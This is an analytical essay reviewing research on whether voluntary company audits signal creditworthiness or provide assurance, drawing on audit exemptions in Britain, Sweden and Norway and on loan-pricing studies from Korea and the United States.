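The average score of all 5,139 companies rose by 3.87 points, so measuring from the sample average amounts to choosing the third row. However, that average rise includes any effect the exemption had on keepers and droppers. If the exemption lowered droppers' scores and didn't affect keepers', g is 5.90, and the average rise understates it. Adjusting for each company's size and performance doesn't solve the problem, because a general rise in scores could remain after the adjustment.

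Companies outside the exemption could show how large the general rise was. Elisabeth Dedman and Asad Kausar, who published another study of the 2004 change in 2012, mention that average scores also rose among larger private companies, which still had to have an audit. They attribute this to growing optimism about the economy. Some of the keepers' 5.90 points therefore probably came from the general improvement, which makes the first row of the table unlikely. But Dedman and Kausar don't say how large the rise was, so the keepers' upgrade could still have been four points, two or none.

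A difference-in-differences with the larger companies as the unaffected group would give an estimate, provided that economic growth affects large and small companies' scores in the same way. Companies only slightly above the new limits would make the most convincing comparison.

Keepers' scores may also have improved because they raised more capital. *The Demand for Audit* found that 15.4 percent of companies with a voluntary audit issued new shares in the following year, compared with 11.2 percent of those without one. New share capital reduces a company's reliance on debt, which should improve its score. But the difference is only about four companies in every hundred, so even if each share issue added 20 points to a score, this would explain less than one of the six points.

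### Does the score itself count a missing audit?

The formula behind a credit score could take points off for a missing audit without anyone considering what kind of company would drop one. If QuiScore worked this way in 2004, it would have lowered the scores of companies that dropped the audit and not changed the scores of those that kept it, as in the last row of the table above.

Published descriptions of the score don't mention audits. Peel (2019), in *The Impact of Filing Micro-Entity Accounts and the Disclosure of Reporting Accountants*, lists the inputs as financial data, industry, information about directors and shareholders, court judgments for unpaid debts, and whether the company files its accounts on time. Brasch and colleagues give a similar list that adds the company's group structure. Neither list is presented as complete, and Peel's describes a scoring model that the agency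 introduced for accounting years starting in April 2014, a decade after the exemption. The database that carried the older scores has since deleted them, which makes the old formula harder to test.

Other agencies' practices vary. According to ICAEW's *Credit scoring in the current environment*, one major agency uses auditors' comments in its scoring algorithm, while others may pass them on to customers without changing the score. In Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* (2016), the accountant Richard Churchill noted that agencies don't disclose how much weight they give an audit, but his "gut" feeling was that they must give it some.

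An agency would have good reason to use this information. In *The value of non-financial information in small and medium-sized enterprise risk management*, Altman, Sabato and Wilson (2010) built models to predict failure from 5.8 million sets of accounts that unlisted British companies filed between 2000 and 2007. About 67,000 of these sets, or 1.2 percent, belonged to companies that failed. Details from audit reports improved the predictions, as did records of creditors' legal action and of companies' filing histories.

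A formula built this way could include a dropped audit as a signal without anyone reasoning about it. If companies that drop their audit fail more often, a statistical model will give them lower scores, whether the cause is weaker accounts or the kind of company that drops an audit. In 2004, though, an agency had no record of what happened to unaudited companies of this size, because there had been hardly any until then. Any penalty in the formula would have had to come from data on the much smaller companies exempted since 1994, or from someone's judgement.

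Peel's own results suggest that the agency reacts to some filing choices and ignores others. Since 2013, the smallest British companies have been allowed to publish an even less detailed balance sheet than other small companies must. Among young companies with assets of up to £316,000, those that chose this option scored about 7.5 points lower than similar companies that did not. For comparison, a court order for an unpaid debt was associated with a score about 12 points lower. But companies that named an outside accountant as the preparer of their accounts scored no higher than those that did not.

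Peel had expected the agency to give higher scores to companies that hired an accountant, since doing so costs money and might reassure outsiders. The result makes it less likely that the agency treats every costly, visible choice as a sign of quality. It doesn't show that audits go unrewarded, because an accountant who prepares accounts doesn't check them as an auditor would. The agency also had less information about companies that filed minimal accounts, which could explain their lower scores without signalling.

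The credit agencies disagreed publicly about whether audit exemptions mattered. After the 2004 change, BCR Publishing reported, Experian assured banks and suppliers that they could still check customers' creditworthiness properly. In 2016, when the government raised the sales limit to £10.2 million, Graydon, which didn't produce QuiScore, warned that companies dropping their audits risked their credit ratings. Colin Sanders, its head of UK operations, told Accountancy Age that audits "provide verification more than anything else". His concern was assurance: he worried that unaudited figures would be open to abuse, and did not suggest that keeping an auditor revealed something about a company.

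### What lenders lose when the auditor leaves

Dedman and Kausar also think that assurance explains much of the difference in scores. Peel reports that they found companies with a voluntary audit scored 11.9 points higher than those without one, after allowing for other differences. They also found that companies that dropped the audit reported less conservatively. Conservative accounts record likely losses promptly but wait for good evidence before recording gains. For example, a company that delays writing off a customer's unpaid bill shows a higher profit this year and may have to reverse it later.

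This would explain why the droppers reported higher profits than the keepers but received lower scores. An agency that suspects that unaudited profits are overstated will give them less weight, even if it doesn't believe that dropping the audit reveals anything about the owner's character or plans. If Dedman and Kausar are right, a mandate provides something lenders value, and repealing it leaves them with worse information about a third of the companies.

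However, laxer accounting after the exemption cannot explain the whole difference in profits, because the companies that dropped the audit were already more profitable in 2003, when both groups' accounts were still audited. *The Demand for Audit* reports a return on assets (profit before tax as a share of total assets) for that year of 11.9 percent for these companies and 7.3 percent for those that voluntarily kept the audit.

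In Lennox and Pittman's sample, the companies that dropped the audit in 2004 already scored nine points lower than the others in 2003, when every company had an auditor. More than half of the 15-point gap in 2004 therefore existed before the exemption. A study that compares audited and unaudited companies after the exemption has to remove this earlier difference statistically. Dedman and Kausar controlled for company characteristics, and their results did not change when they tested a correction for self-selection. Lennox and Pittman followed the same companies from one year to the next, which directly removes any lasting difference between them. Neither study can rule out that scores changed in 2004 for other reasons.

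Dedman and Kausar also dispute the claim that assurance stayed constant. They argue that a clean test of signalling requires this, but the expected level of assurance falls when a mandate ends because some companies stop having audits. Lennox and Pittman have a reasonable answer for the keepers alone, since each had an auditor in both years. But their measure compares keepers with an average that includes droppers. When the droppers lose the auditor's assurance, that average falls and the keepers appear to improve, even if nobody has inferred anything from the keepers' choice.

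The assurance provided by an audit might also have changed for companies that kept their audits. Once a client can drop its audit, an auditor who wants to keep the fee may be more reluctant to challenge the client's accounts. But a company that wants an audit may ask for a more thorough one than the law would have required. Either change would affect what lenders learn from the audit, but they could not detect it just from knowing that a company had an auditor in both years.

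Both studies leave out most small companies. As Peel points out, they cover only companies that published full accounts, although the law allowed small companies to publish just a shortened balance sheet. By 2009/10, 84.7 percent of small independent companies filed shortened, unaudited accounts, and only 3.2 percent had an auditor. Many of the 84.7 percent were tiny businesses that had been exempt from the audit for years. Still, neither study includes companies that dropped the auditor and stopped publishing their profits at the same time, and these might worry a lender more than companies that dropped only the audit.

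### Were the keepers riskier?

*The Demand for Audit*, by Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, concludes that riskier companies were more likely to buy a voluntary audit, the opposite of what we would expect if keeping an audit signals creditworthiness. The paper covers 6,274 newly exempt companies from 2004 to 2006. The averages below combine the three years unless the table gives a date.

| | With a voluntary audit | Without an audit |
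|---|---|---|
| Have at least one subsidiary | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Number of directors | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Number of shareholders | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Return on assets in 2003 | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| Used a Big Four audit firm in 2003 | 6.7% | 3.1% |

The finding about risk is based on profits and the kinds of assets companies held. Less profitable companies were more likely to keep the audit. So were companies with a larger share of their assets in stock, unpaid customer bills or cash, after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The link with low profits held among companies of similar size, but it weakened over the three years and was no longer significant in 2006.

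These effects were small. The study's coefficients imply that, for a company with an average chance of keeping its audit, a ten-percentage-point higher return on assets lowered that chance by less than one percentage point. Having a subsidiary raised it by about 13 points, and each extra director raised it by four to five. Companies kept their auditors mainly because they were larger and more complicated, and had more people who needed to trust their accounts.

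The researchers also define risk differently from a credit score. They counted stock, unpaid bills and cash as risky partly because auditors find them hard to verify. But creditors like a company to have plenty of cash, which makes it less likely to run out of money. The two measures closest to a lender's idea of risk are how much a company owes and how easily its profits cover its interest payments. The amount owed had a significant link with keeping the audit only in 2005, and interest cover had none. Credit scores combine many such facts, and in Lennox and Pittman's study the companies that kept the audit had better scores even in 2003.

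So companies that kept the audit could be less profitable and still less likely to go bankrupt. Low profits may even give an honest company more reason to stay audited, because outsiders are more likely to suspect a struggling company of making its figures look better than they are. Keeping the audit would then give lenders a useful signal that the accounts are honest, but not necessarily that the company is safe. This explanation would fit both studies, though neither tests it.

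Signalling theory is also about what outsiders can't already see. A lender that has read the accounts knows a company's profits, debts and size, and should respond to the choice of an audit only if it reveals something more. The characteristics in *The Demand for Audit* explain only a small part of which companies kept the audit. Hidden differences in quality could explain some of the rest, but so could differences unrelated to quality, such as an owner's habits or an accountant's advice.

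Many companies had little reason to pay for an audit as a signal of quality. The average company in the study had assets of about £1.2 million and debts equal to 21 percent of assets, or roughly £250,000. The average audit fee in 2003 was about £5,100. To recover that through cheaper borrowing alone, a company with £250,000 of debt would need an interest rate two percentage points lower. About a third of companies reported no interest costs, and a safe company with no loan could drop its auditor and lose nothing, even if its credit score fell.

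Some companies with loans had little choice about keeping the audit. *The Demand for Audit* cites interviews with directors of 32 small British companies, where decisions about voluntary audits depended largely on what lenders required. A company whose loan agreement requires an audit will keep it whether the company is strong or weak, so the audit mainly shows that the company has a lender. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7,420 small private firms, describes voluntary audits in its subtitle as "a reflection of risk".

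Some companies that kept the audit in 2004 had probably not chosen to. *The Demand for Audit* reports that the share of companies with an audit fell from 71 percent in 2004 to 60 percent in 2005 and 52 percent in 2006. It suggests that some companies were late to learn that they could opt out, and that others needed time to renegotiate their agreements with banks. Lennox and Pittman measured credit scores in 2004, when many of these companies still had an audit. If keeping an audit was a signal, it should have become stronger by 2006, when a company that still had an auditor was more likely to have chosen one.

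## Whether lenders reward a voluntary audit: Britain, Korea and the United States

Banks, unlike credit agencies, have money at stake in the companies they assess. If banks value a company's choice to stay audited, they should lend it more or charge it less interest than they would a similar company that dropped its auditor. Interest rates show only part of this reward, because a company that no bank will lend to has no interest rate.

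### Borrowing after the British exemption

Kausar, Shroff and White (2016), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, used the British exemption to study what happened once lenders could see that companies had chosen to be audited. As in Lennox and Pittman's study, these companies had an auditor both before and after the exemption. Their debt rose by 4 to 7 percent, investment by 7 to 12 percent and operating income by 6 to 12 percent, while their cost of debt fell by 4 to 9 percent.

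That fall is a proportion of the interest rate, so a company that had paid 7 percent would now pay between 6.4 and 6.7 percent. The average newly exempt company owed about £250,000, so it would save between £700 and £1,600 a year, well short of the average audit fee of £5,100. The extra profit could be worth more. A company with £1.2 million of assets and the keepers' typical 7.3 percent return earns about £88,000, so a 6 to 12 percent increase would add between £5,300 and £10,500. These estimates combine averages from different samples, but they suggest that keepers gained more from expanding than from cheaper loans.

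Kausar and colleagues also looked at companies that came back under the mandate. Lenders could no longer tell whether these companies would have chosen an audit. The companies' debt and investment fell, and their cost of debt rose. A growing economy can't easily explain changes in both directions. However, a company usually comes back under the mandate by outgrowing the exemption, and one that has just grown quickly may borrow and invest less afterwards anyway.

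The effects were stronger among financially constrained companies, which cannot raise enough money for all their worthwhile projects, and weaker among companies with other ways to overcome lenders' doubts. This supports the idea that lenders learned something. Suppose a bank is too doubtful to finance one company's good £100,000 project, while another company has enough cash for everything it wants to do. Reassuring news about both would help the first company borrow for its project without changing what the second one does. If keepers had grown only because demand for their products was rising, companies with plenty of cash should have grown as well.

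It is less clear that lenders were responding to a company's choice to keep its audit. A bank might grant a new loan on condition that the company keeps its auditor, and constrained companies are the most likely to accept such terms. Debt and investment would then rise at companies that kept the audit, even though the bank had inferred nothing from it. Some of these companies were probably also planning to raise money already, since *The Demand for Audit* found that companies that kept the audit were more likely to issue shares in the following year. A plan to expand could therefore explain both the audit and the borrowing.

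### American companies that never had a mandate

Most private companies in the United States have never been required to have an audit, so researchers there cannot study what happens when a requirement ends. They instead compare audited companies with unaudited ones, which mixes the effect of the assurance an audit provides with the effect of the signal sent by choosing one. Minnis and Shroff (2017) explain in *Why regulate private firm disclosure and auditing?* that the main American studies tried to remove the effect of a company's choice, whereas Kausar and colleagues tried to isolate it.

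Blackwell, Noland and Winters (1998), in *The Value of Auditor Assurance*, examined 212 revolving credit agreements, which allow a company to borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. The audited companies, 37 percent of the total, were riskier than the others but paid interest rates about 0.25 percentage points lower. The saving covered between 28 and 50 percent of the audit fee. Because the data came from banks' own files and were limited to one kind of loan, the interest rates are more reliable than in most such studies. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the audit's assurance from the effect of the signal it sends, and the bank may have required the audit.

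Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, used a much larger database that the company Sageworks compiled from accounting firms and banks. His sample has 26,005 yearly observations of private companies from 2001 to 2008. About a quarter of the accounts were audited. An outside accountant prepared or reviewed the rest, which involves less checking than an audit.

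A well-run company may be more likely both to buy an audit and to get a low interest rate. To deal with this, Minnis estimated three equations together. One predicts which companies buy an audit, and the other two predict the interest rates of audited and unaudited companies. The method allows for hidden factors that affect both the audit decision and the interest rate. Minnis then predicted what every company would pay with an audit and without one:

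effect of an audit = average predicted rate with an audit − average predicted rate without one

The answer was −64 basis points. On the average company's debt of $3.6 million, that saves about $23,000 a year.

Minnis also found evidence that assurance was responsible for at least part of the saving. Interest rates depended more on a company's accounts when an auditor had checked them. For example, companies with more of their assets in property and equipment paid lower rates, and a typical difference in that share lowered the rate by 39 basis points more for audited companies than for unaudited ones. If an audit were only a signal, a bank might give every audited company a similar discount and give its accounts no extra weight. The profits in audited accounts were also a better guide to the next year's cash flow.

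A voluntary audit could still signal quality. If honest managers are more likely to buy audits, a bank has reason to rely more on audited figures, even if the auditor corrects nothing. Careful managers may also produce accounts that predict cash flow well without an auditor's help.

Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, raises several doubts about the size of the saving, which a later version of Minnis's paper put at 69 basis points. The three-equation method needs a variable that affects whether a company buys an audit but is otherwise unrelated to its interest rate. Minnis used the share of companies with an audit in each state, reasoning that states have different rules for accountants. That share ranged from 8.1 to 38.5 percent, and these rules seem unlikely to explain such a wide range. Differences in wealth or industry might,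 but those could also affect interest rates.

Minnis had no data on individual loans, so he estimated each company's interest rate by dividing its interest expense by its debt. Cassar points out that an audit can change this estimate without changing what any lender charges. Suppose a company pays $70,000 in interest on $1 million of recorded debt, an apparent rate of 7 percent. An auditor then finds that the company also owes its owner $100,000, interest-free. The apparent rate falls by 64 basis points, to 6.36 percent, although the company still pays the same interest.

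Loan terms could matter too. In a 2003 Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, Cassar found that fixed-rate loans cost 145 basis points more than floating-rate ones. For this alone to explain a 64-point difference, the share of fixed-rate loans would have to be 44 percentage points lower among audited companies than among unaudited ones, which seems unlikely. But smaller differences in several terms, such as collateral and loan length, could add up. In the same survey, the link between audits and interest rates was no longer significant once Cassar controlled for company size.

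### Voluntary and compulsory first audits in Korea

South Korea offers a better way to separate signal from assurance, because its law required private companies to have an audit only above a certain size. *Voluntary audits and the cost of debt capital for privately held firms* (Kim, Simunic and colleagues, 2011) uses 9,168 yearly observations of Korean companies from 1987 to 2002. In an early version of the study, audited companies paid about 60 basis points less interest than unaudited ones.

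The most useful comparison is among companies that had gone without an audit and then got one. Some did so voluntarily, while others had to because they had come under the mandate. Lenders gained an auditor's assurance about both groups, but only the volunteers had made a choice that could serve as a signal. If the audits were equally good, then

volunteers' saving = assurance + signal

saving of companies under the mandate = assurance

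Interest rates fell more for companies that chose an audit, as expected if that choice signals quality. Cassar counts 840 companies in the Korean data that changed audit status, compared with 31 in Minnis's data.

Kim and colleagues concluded that a voluntary audit adds more to the credibility of a company's accounts than a compulsory one. Volunteers may buy better audits, as the higher fees paid in 2003 by British companies that kept an auditor might suggest. If so, some of the difference comes from assurance rather than the signal. The timing of the audits also complicates the comparison, because a company that crosses a legal threshold needs an auditor whether or not it is seeking a loan, whereas a volunteer may hire one because a bank has offered it a cheaper loan on that condition. The Korean result is still better evidence than the American ones that a voluntary audit signals quality,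 because both groups in the Korean comparison gained an auditor.

### Where audited companies pay more

More recent studies have found the opposite relationship. Tervo and Jokipii (2018), in *The value of a voluntary audit in debt financing*, used 5,254 observations of small private companies from 2007 to 2012 and found that those with a voluntary audit paid slightly higher interest rates. Ichev and colleagues, using data from 2006 to 2022, found a much larger difference of about 1.7 percentage points, with some estimates higher still. The pattern was the same whether or not the auditor was a Big Four firm.

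They also found that profits predicted future performance less accurately at audited companies than at unaudited ones, whereas Minnis had found the opposite. Their explanation is that risky companies use a voluntary audit to get loans that banks would otherwise refuse them, and that the interest rate reflects the risk.

In that case audited companies can pay higher interest rates on average even if an audit never raises anyone's rate. Suppose there are 100 safe companies and 100 risky ones. Banks lend to the safe companies at 5 percent with or without an audit, and 20 of them have one. Banks lend to a risky company only if it has an audit, and charge 8 percent. If 50 risky companies buy an audit and every company that can borrow does, the average rates are as follows.

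| | Safe borrowers | Risky borrowers | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an audit | 20 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Without an audit | 80 | 0 | 5.0% |

The audited companies pay 2.1 points more, but the audit helped 50 of them borrow at all. The 50 risky companies without an audit don't appear in the table because they have no loans. A study of interest rates would therefore leave out the audit's main benefit and make it look harmful.

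The example does not support the idea that an audit signals quality. Half of all the companies are risky, but 71 percent of those with an audit are. A bank that knew nothing else about a company should treat its voluntary audit as a warning, although it would still have good reason to value the auditor's work.

In a representative sample of 1,481 private American companies, Allee and Yohn found that those with audited accounts were more likely to get credit but did not pay lower interest rates. In Blackwell's study, by contrast, audited borrowers paid lower rates even though they were riskier than the others. The studies cover different countries, periods and company sizes, and they adjust for risk in different ways, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

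*Save Money to Lose Money?*, from the University of Edinburgh Business School, describes research by Shuo Wang and colleagues on Canadian public companies that went without a voluntary review by an outside auditor. These companies' cost of debt was 0.3 percent a year higher, and the extra interest came to more than the review would have cost. Lenders may have charged more because they lacked the assurance a review provides, because they took its absence as a bad sign, or both.

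### Audits that lenders require

Cassar notes that a lender can require an audit before it makes a large loan for day-to-day operations or a loan secured on customers' unpaid bills. Insurers sometimes require audits too.

Some loan agreements also require an auditor to assure the lender that the borrower is keeping its financial covenants, which are promises such as holding debt below a set multiple of profit. Baylis, Burnap and colleagues, in *Private lenders' demand for audit*, found that these clauses were more common where the agreement relied heavily on accounting figures or adjusted profits in complicated ways, and where the borrower had more assets that are hard to seize, such as patents. In these cases, the auditor's presence reflects the loan and the borrower's assets as much as the borrower's quality.

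Lenders' demands for audits also change with the economy. In *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification*, Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland (2017) studied financial statements that banks collected between 2002 and 2011, and found that banks collected fewer audited statements from construction companies during the housing boom. A builder might therefore have dropped its auditor in 2005 because its bank had stopped asking for audited accounts. An outsider could have mistaken this for a sign that the builder's quality was worsening.

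To test whether keeping an auditor works as a signal, researchers could compare companies whose loan agreements required an audit with companies that kept one voluntarily. If only the voluntary group got better terms on their next loan, that would be good evidence that lenders valued the choice. If both groups gained equally, the more likely reason would be the assurance that an audit provides.

A bank's audit requirement can still reveal something about a company if the company can choose to pay a higher interest rate instead. Suppose the bank will lend £500,000 at 7 percent with a yearly audit and at 8 percent without one. The audit saves the company £5,000 a year in interest. If the audit costs £4,000, a company with sound accounts will choose it, while one that expects the auditor to find problems may prefer the higher rate.

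## Sweden and Norway after 2011: tax, fraud and auditor resignations

A bank can charge a company more for dropping its auditor, but a tax office can't, and neither can an honest business whose competitor hides sales. Sweden and Norway ended their audit mandates for small companies within six months of each other. Researchers there have since used tax inspections and criminal records to study how the change affected people outside the firm.

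### The two exemptions

Until November 2010, every Swedish limited company had to have an auditor. Norway had the same rule until May 2011. Both countries then exempted companies below certain limits.

| | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | SEK 3 million (about €270,000) | NOK 5 million (about €500,000) |
| Assets | SEK 1.5 million | NOK 20 million |
| Employees | 3 | 10 |
| To qualify, a company must | exceed no more than one limit | stay within all three |

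Sweden's limits are far lower than the inquiry before the reform recommended. The inquiry proposed SEK 83 million in sales, SEK 41.5 million in assets and 50 employees, according to Svenskt Näringsliv (2016), a business lobby. Norway has since raised its limits to NOK 7 million in sales and NOK 27 million in assets, according to the Brønnøysund Register Centre's *Audit requirements for limited companies*.

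The Swedish exemption covered about 250,000 companies, or 70 percent of the total. By the end of 2015, 60 percent of eligible companies had no audit, although the government had expected only 40 percent to drop it. These figures come from *Avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2017), a report on the reform by Sweden's National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen). In Norway, 30 percent of limited companies had no auditor in 2012, but they earned only 1.5 percent of all companies' revenue, according to Langli's *Evaluering av unntak for revisjonsplikt i små aksjeselskaper* (2015), an evaluation for the finance ministry.

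In both countries, companies kept their auditors by default. A Swedish company had to change its articles of association to drop the audit, and a Norwegian one needed a two-thirds vote of its owners. Some companies therefore kept an auditor without really choosing to, as in Britain.

### What Norwegian tax inspectors found

After the exemption, Norway's tax directorate inspected a representative sample of 2,117 companies. Downing and Langli (2019), in *Audit exemptions and compliance with tax and accounting regulations*, used the results to score how well each company followed the rules. Companies that had dropped their auditor scored lower than those that had kept one. Their scores also fell after they stopped having audits, which suggests that the auditor's checking had made a difference and that the gap didn't only reflect the kind of company that drops its auditor. Some avoided the fall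 entirely by paying an outside accountant or auditor to prepare their accounts, so they had needed help with bookkeeping, which they could buy without an audit.

Langli's evaluation found that tax returns became less accurate, but he saw little sign that companies that dropped their auditors were hiding more income to evade tax. He compared their reported results over time with those of companies that kept their auditors, and saw such signs only in a few industries, which contained 2.6 percent of all companies.

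The inspectors collected NOK 19.9 million in extra tax, penalties and interest. Droppers made up 43 percent of the inspected companies but owed only 16 percent of the money, an average of about NOK 3,500 each, compared with NOK 13,800 for keepers. Keepers were generally larger and had more tax to report, so the difference doesn't show that auditors encourage evasion. Still, targeting companies because they had no auditor would have been a poor way to find unpaid tax. Langli estimates that inspecting keepers would bring in more than it cost, while inspecting droppers would lose money.

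Langli also studied why companies dropped their auditors. The most important factors were a company's size and whether it used an outside accountant. Its record of following rules and meeting deadlines and any past criticism from its auditor made very little difference. Companies that dropped their auditors had paid 8.6 percent more for audits than comparable companies that kept theirs, so some may have left because they thought the price too high. In Britain, the companies that dropped their auditors had paid less than those that kept them.

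If dropping the audit revealed so little about a company's type, lenders had no reason to penalize companies for doing so. Langli found no sign that companies that dropped the audit paid higher interest rates or had more trouble getting credit. But his data end in 2012, and he warned that the audit market might still have been adjusting.

He estimated that companies that dropped their auditor saved an average of about NOK 20,000 each in 2012. Companies as a whole saved NOK 1.6 billion, partly because audit prices stopped rising for those that kept their auditors. Tax officials estimated that they spent an extra 25 minutes, on average, on the return of each company that had dropped its auditor. For all 79,000 sets of unaudited accounts that year, that would be about 33,000 hours. Even at NOK 1,000 an hour, the extra work would cost only 2 percent of what companies saved. Any serious cost to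 the public would therefore have to come from lost tax or undetected crime.

### Sweden's case for bringing the mandate back

Riksrevisionen concluded that the Swedish exemption did more harm than good and recommended restoring the mandate. The average company that dropped its audit saved about SEK 10,000 in audit fees, less than 1 percent of its sales. For 175,000 companies, that adds up to SEK 1.75 billion a year.

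The government had hoped that these savings would help companies grow. To test this, the office compared droppers and keepers in a sample of about 11,000 companies, selected so that the two groups had similar growth, profits and tax payments up to 2010. Four years after the reform, the droppers' sales were almost 10 percent lower than the keepers', and they had about 9 percent fewer employees. Between 2011 and 2015 they paid nearly 7 percent less corporate tax. Profit margins and survival rates were about the same in both groups.

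The office thought the most likely explanation was that owners without an auditor underreported their business to avoid tax, but its evidence is indirect. Hiding sales while deducting every cost would lower a company's profit margin. Margins hardly changed, so owners would have had to hide costs too, perhaps by paying workers in cash. That would fit the fall in employees, but so would a real decline in business. A plumber nearing retirement, for example, might take fewer jobs and drop the auditor because the company no longer needs one. The office considered such plans an unlikely explanation because the two groups had grown alike before the reform, but companies with similar past growth can have owners with different plans.

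Dong, Tylaite and Wilson (2023) found more tax avoidance among small Swedish companies when audits were voluntary, according to Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues in *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* (2026). This supports the office's concern about tax revenue. But avoidance can include legal ways of reducing a tax bill, so the result doesn't establish that companies that dropped their auditors hid income.

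The authorities also lost information. Officials at the Economic Crime Authority estimated that auditors had sent them about 300 reports of suspected crime a year before the exemption, and said that they now received almost none. The earlier figure was only about one report for every 1,200 companies. At the Tax Agency, audit reports containing criticism fell from about 5,000 to 1,500 a year. The Companies Registration Office sent back nearly 9 percent of annual accounts for formal errors, up from 6 percent. Officials also told Riksrevisionen that investigators were discovering economic crime later, often only after a bankruptcy.

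Companies in some high-risk trades were especially likely to go without an audit. In the group that includes hairdressing, beauty care and laundry, where customers often pay in cash, 77 percent of eligible companies had no audit. But the share was also 69 percent in health care and 67 percent in computer programming, so the lack of an auditor was a poor indicator of a risky business.

The Tax Agency asks companies whether they had an audit but doesn't use the answer to choose which ones to inspect. Its officials said most lost tax comes from things that don't appear in the books, such as undeclared work. If they are right, an auditor checking the books would often miss those losses.

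Before the reform, the government forecast that it would lose SEK 1.3 billion a year in tax revenue, close to what companies later saved in fees. These are different kinds of cost, because an audit uses up an accountant's working time, while unpaid tax moves money from the public to the company's owners. A government might reasonably object to that transfer even if it left the country as a whole no poorer.

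Sweden kept the exemption. In March 2026, the small-business lobby Företagarna called for higher limits in its paper *Höjd gräns för revisionsplikt skulle spara företagen miljardbelopp*.

### Fraud among bankrupt companies

If audits prevent crime, companies that drop them should commit more of it. Alexeyeva and colleagues tested this on 6,271 bankrupt Swedish companies that were small enough to go without an audit, using their accounts from 2011 to 2016. Of these companies, 2,823 had an audit about two years before the bankruptcy. They checked crime records to see whether the authorities suspected any board member of fraud within two years after the bankruptcy.

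| Companies with a suspected board member | Audited | Unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Tax fraud | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Other fraud, including embezzlement and money laundering | 4.5% | 5.6% |

After adjusting for differences between the companies and their boards, the researchers found no consistent evidence that audits reduce fraud. One difference-in-differences test matched these companies with similar ones that failed while audits were still compulsory. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of going unaudited on accounting fraud ran from a decrease of 1.3 percentage points to an increase of 3.8 points. Audits could still prevent some accounting fraud, but this result makes a large effect unlikely.

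The evidence on other fraud is less reassuring. In the same test, going unaudited raised it by 2.1 percentage points, a large increase given that such fraud was found at about 5 percent of companies. The researchers gave this result less weight because it disappeared under another method, which predicts whether a company drops its audit from how many others in the same town and industry do. But that method was too imprecise to rule out a 2-point rise. It estimated that going unaudited lowered other fraud by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

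One advantage of studying bankrupt companies is that a trustee goes through the books after a bankruptcy, so fraud is likely to come to light whether or not the company had an auditor. The disadvantage is that the study leaves out every company that stayed in business, and audits may affect which fraudulent companies fail.

Suppose audits halve fraud, so that 40 of 1,000 audited companies are fraudulent, compared with 80 of 1,000 unaudited ones. Auditors expose many of the 40, and 24 of the 40 go bankrupt, as do 24 of the 80. If 76 honest companies also fail in each group, a study of bankruptcies will find fraud at 24 percent of the bankrupt companies in both groups and conclude that audits make no difference. Survival rates would be equal too, so the similar rates that Riksrevisionen found don't rule this out.

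Swedish law also defines accounting fraud broadly enough to include missing bookkeeping and even late accounts, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. Many of the suspects may have been disorganised owners of failing businesses who didn't mean to deceive anyone and whom an auditor might have helped.

### When the auditor leaves

Outsiders can learn more from an auditor's resignation than from a company's decision to drop its audit, because the auditor has seen the books and gives up a fee by leaving. Swedish auditors must report suspected crimes, but reporting takes time and carries risks, and the client may be the one paying for the work, so resigning is often easier. Outsiders can still see the resignation, because the auditor must notify the Companies Registration Office when an engagement ends early.

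The authorities suspected accounting fraud at 38.3 percent of the bankrupt companies whose auditor had left in the previous two years, compared with 22.5 percent of the other bankrupt companies. After adjustment, the difference was still 14 to 16 percentage points. It was about 20 points in smaller towns but only 9 in big-city areas. Alexeyeva and colleagues think this is because small-town auditors know their clients better.

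An auditor's departure is a warning sign for creditors but not proof of accounting fraud, because in more than 60 percent of cases no suspicion of fraud followed. Auditors also leave over unpaid fees. The records don't show whether the auditor or the company ended the engagement, so some of these "resignations" may have been dismissals.

The link between auditor departures and suspected accounting fraud became stronger once audits were voluntary. The study's coefficients imply the following increases in suspected fraud when an auditor left in the two years before bankruptcy.

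| | 2005–2010 | 2011–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies small enough for the exemption | 6.5 points | 14.8 points | +8.3 |
| Slightly larger companies, still under the mandate | 9.1 points | 8.7 points | −0.4 |

A plausible reason is that the mandate forced struggling companies to keep auditors they couldn't afford, so auditors often left because of unpaid bills. Under the exemption, such a company can drop its auditor at the end of the year, so when an auditor leaves early, the reason is more likely to be a problem in the accounts. The size of the change is uncertain because the researchers based their margins of error on just two groups of companies, which is too few for a reliable test.

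The warning from an auditor's resignation also became rarer. Under the mandate, 21.4 percent of the small companies that failed had lost their auditor in the two years before failure, compared with 8.8 percent under the exemption. More than half of the companies that failed under the exemption had no audit two years earlier, so they had no auditor who could resign. Their creditors could learn something from the earlier decision to drop the audit, but they got no later warning from someone who had seen the accounts.

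### Owners, suppliers and other companies

An auditor may also affect how much money owners take out of a company. In *Adults in the room?* (2024), Lyngstadås and Mauritzen compared Norwegian companies just below the size limits for mandatory audits with others just above them. Going without an audit raised a company's yearly dividend by NOK 35,000 to 85,000 on average, when the typical dividend was about NOK 136,000. An audit cost NOK 14,000 to 20,000, so owners took out more than they saved in fees. The researchers suggest that auditors insist on cautious accounts, which show lower profits and so leave less to pay out.

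Money paid to a company's owners is no longer available to its creditors if the company later fails. A bank can protect itself by limiting dividends in the loan agreement, but a supplier waiting for payment on one delivery rarely has that power. The study covers only companies that stayed active from 2005 to 2015, so it can't show whether higher dividends left any creditors unpaid. Companies below the limits also chose whether to drop the audit, and owners who wanted to take money out may have been keener to drop it.

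Reliable accounts could benefit other companies too, by helping investors and competitors see where money and workers would be most productive. Breuer tested this idea in a 2021 study of European audit mandates. According to Alexeyeva and colleagues, he found that mandates had a positive effect on measures such as productivity, but the effect was small and not robust. This is weak support for making small companies buy audits for the good of the wider economy.

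### Costs that lenders don't charge for

Lenders have little reason to charge higher interest to a borrower that evades tax. Until the tax office finds out, evasion leaves the borrower with more money to repay the bank. The cost falls on other taxpayers and on competitors who pay what they owe.

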